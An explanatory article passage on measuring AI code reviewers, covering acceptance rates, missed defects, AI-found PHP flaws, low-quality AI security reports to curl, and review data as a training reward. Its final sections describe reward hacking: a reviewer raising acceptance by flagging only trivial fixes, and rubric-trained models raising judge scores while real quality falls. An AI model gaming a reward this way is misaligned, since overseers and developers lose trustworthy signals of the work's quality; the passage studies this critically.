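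Acceptance can also overstate how many problems developers fix. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity below one but accepts −3. After a reviewer objects, the developer first reformats the line without changing what it does. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version is correct, but then an edit to a helper function lets zero through again. A rule that counts any changed line as a repair would mark the problem as solved after the reformatting and never update that result.

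Alenezi tested that rule on artificial histories of 441 review comments. When the problem was still present, the rule marked it as resolved 72.9% of the time. The histories deliberately included misleading edits, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the mistake occurs in real projects.

A useful automated reviewer does not necessarily speed up the work. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, developers accepted nearly three-quarters of the comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although it fell by half in one project.

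### Misses leave no comment

An acceptance rate covers only the comments a reviewer made, so it leaves out the problems the reviewer missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes contain a defect, and developers accept only correct comments. One reviewer comments on 10 changes and is right about 9. Another comments on 120 and is right about 80. The first has an acceptance rate of 90% but misses 91 defects, while the second has an acceptance rate of 67% and misses 20. The second would be a much better reward, with a separation of 0.76 compared with 0.09.

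Human reviewers might catch some of what the AI misses, but often none leaves a comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had at least one from a person. Maintainers may have read some of the others without commenting, but most of these pull requests have no written human review to compare with an AI reviewer's when it raises no problems.

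### The PHP audits and false security reports

Security audits sometimes find flaws that earlier reviewers missed. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026). The reports were not false alarms, since within days attackers had exploited decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026).

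The audits show that current models can help find serious flaws in widely used code that people had already examined. But we can't calculate the models' error rates from two confirmed flaws without also knowing how many wrong reports the researchers had to discard and how many other flaws the models overlooked.

Maintainers of other projects have had to discard bad reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described real vulnerabilities. He regarded about 20% as worthless AI output. Those reports came from older models, and the PHP researchers had the expertise to check a finding before sending it.

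### From review records to a training reward

Companies that run AI reviewers collect thousands of developers' reactions that could serve as training data for a judge. A judge trained to predict those reactions learns what persuades developers as well as what is correct. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the best predictor that a developer would resolve a comment was whether it included replacement code, and developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. A reviewer could raise its acceptance rate by commenting only on small problems with one-line fixes and ignoring design flaws.

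The code in review records was also written under little pressure to fool the reviewer, so a grader's good record there doesn't rule out reward hacking in training. In September 2026, Scale Labs reported that models trained on rubrics can earn steadily higher scores from a judge while the true quality of their answers falls.

FrontierCode's hack reports test for such exploitation more directly, but the labor they require limits how far trainers can copy them. At 40 hours per task, writing rubrics for the 24,000 tasks in Wu and colleagues' training set would take 960,000 hours. Trainers are more likely to have models write the rubrics, although Google's judge was much less accurate with model-written drafts than with versions people had edited.

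A company could estimate its reviewer's misses by having experts check a random sample of the changes it passed. Suppose the reviewer correctly flags 400 defective changes and passes 10,000 others, and experts find defects in 6 of 200 passed changes. That suggests about 300 misses and a recall of 57%. With a sample this small, the recall could be from about 38% to 78%. The estimate also applies only to the code the company's developers were writing at the time. A trainer would have to repeat the check on the model's own attempts as training changes them.
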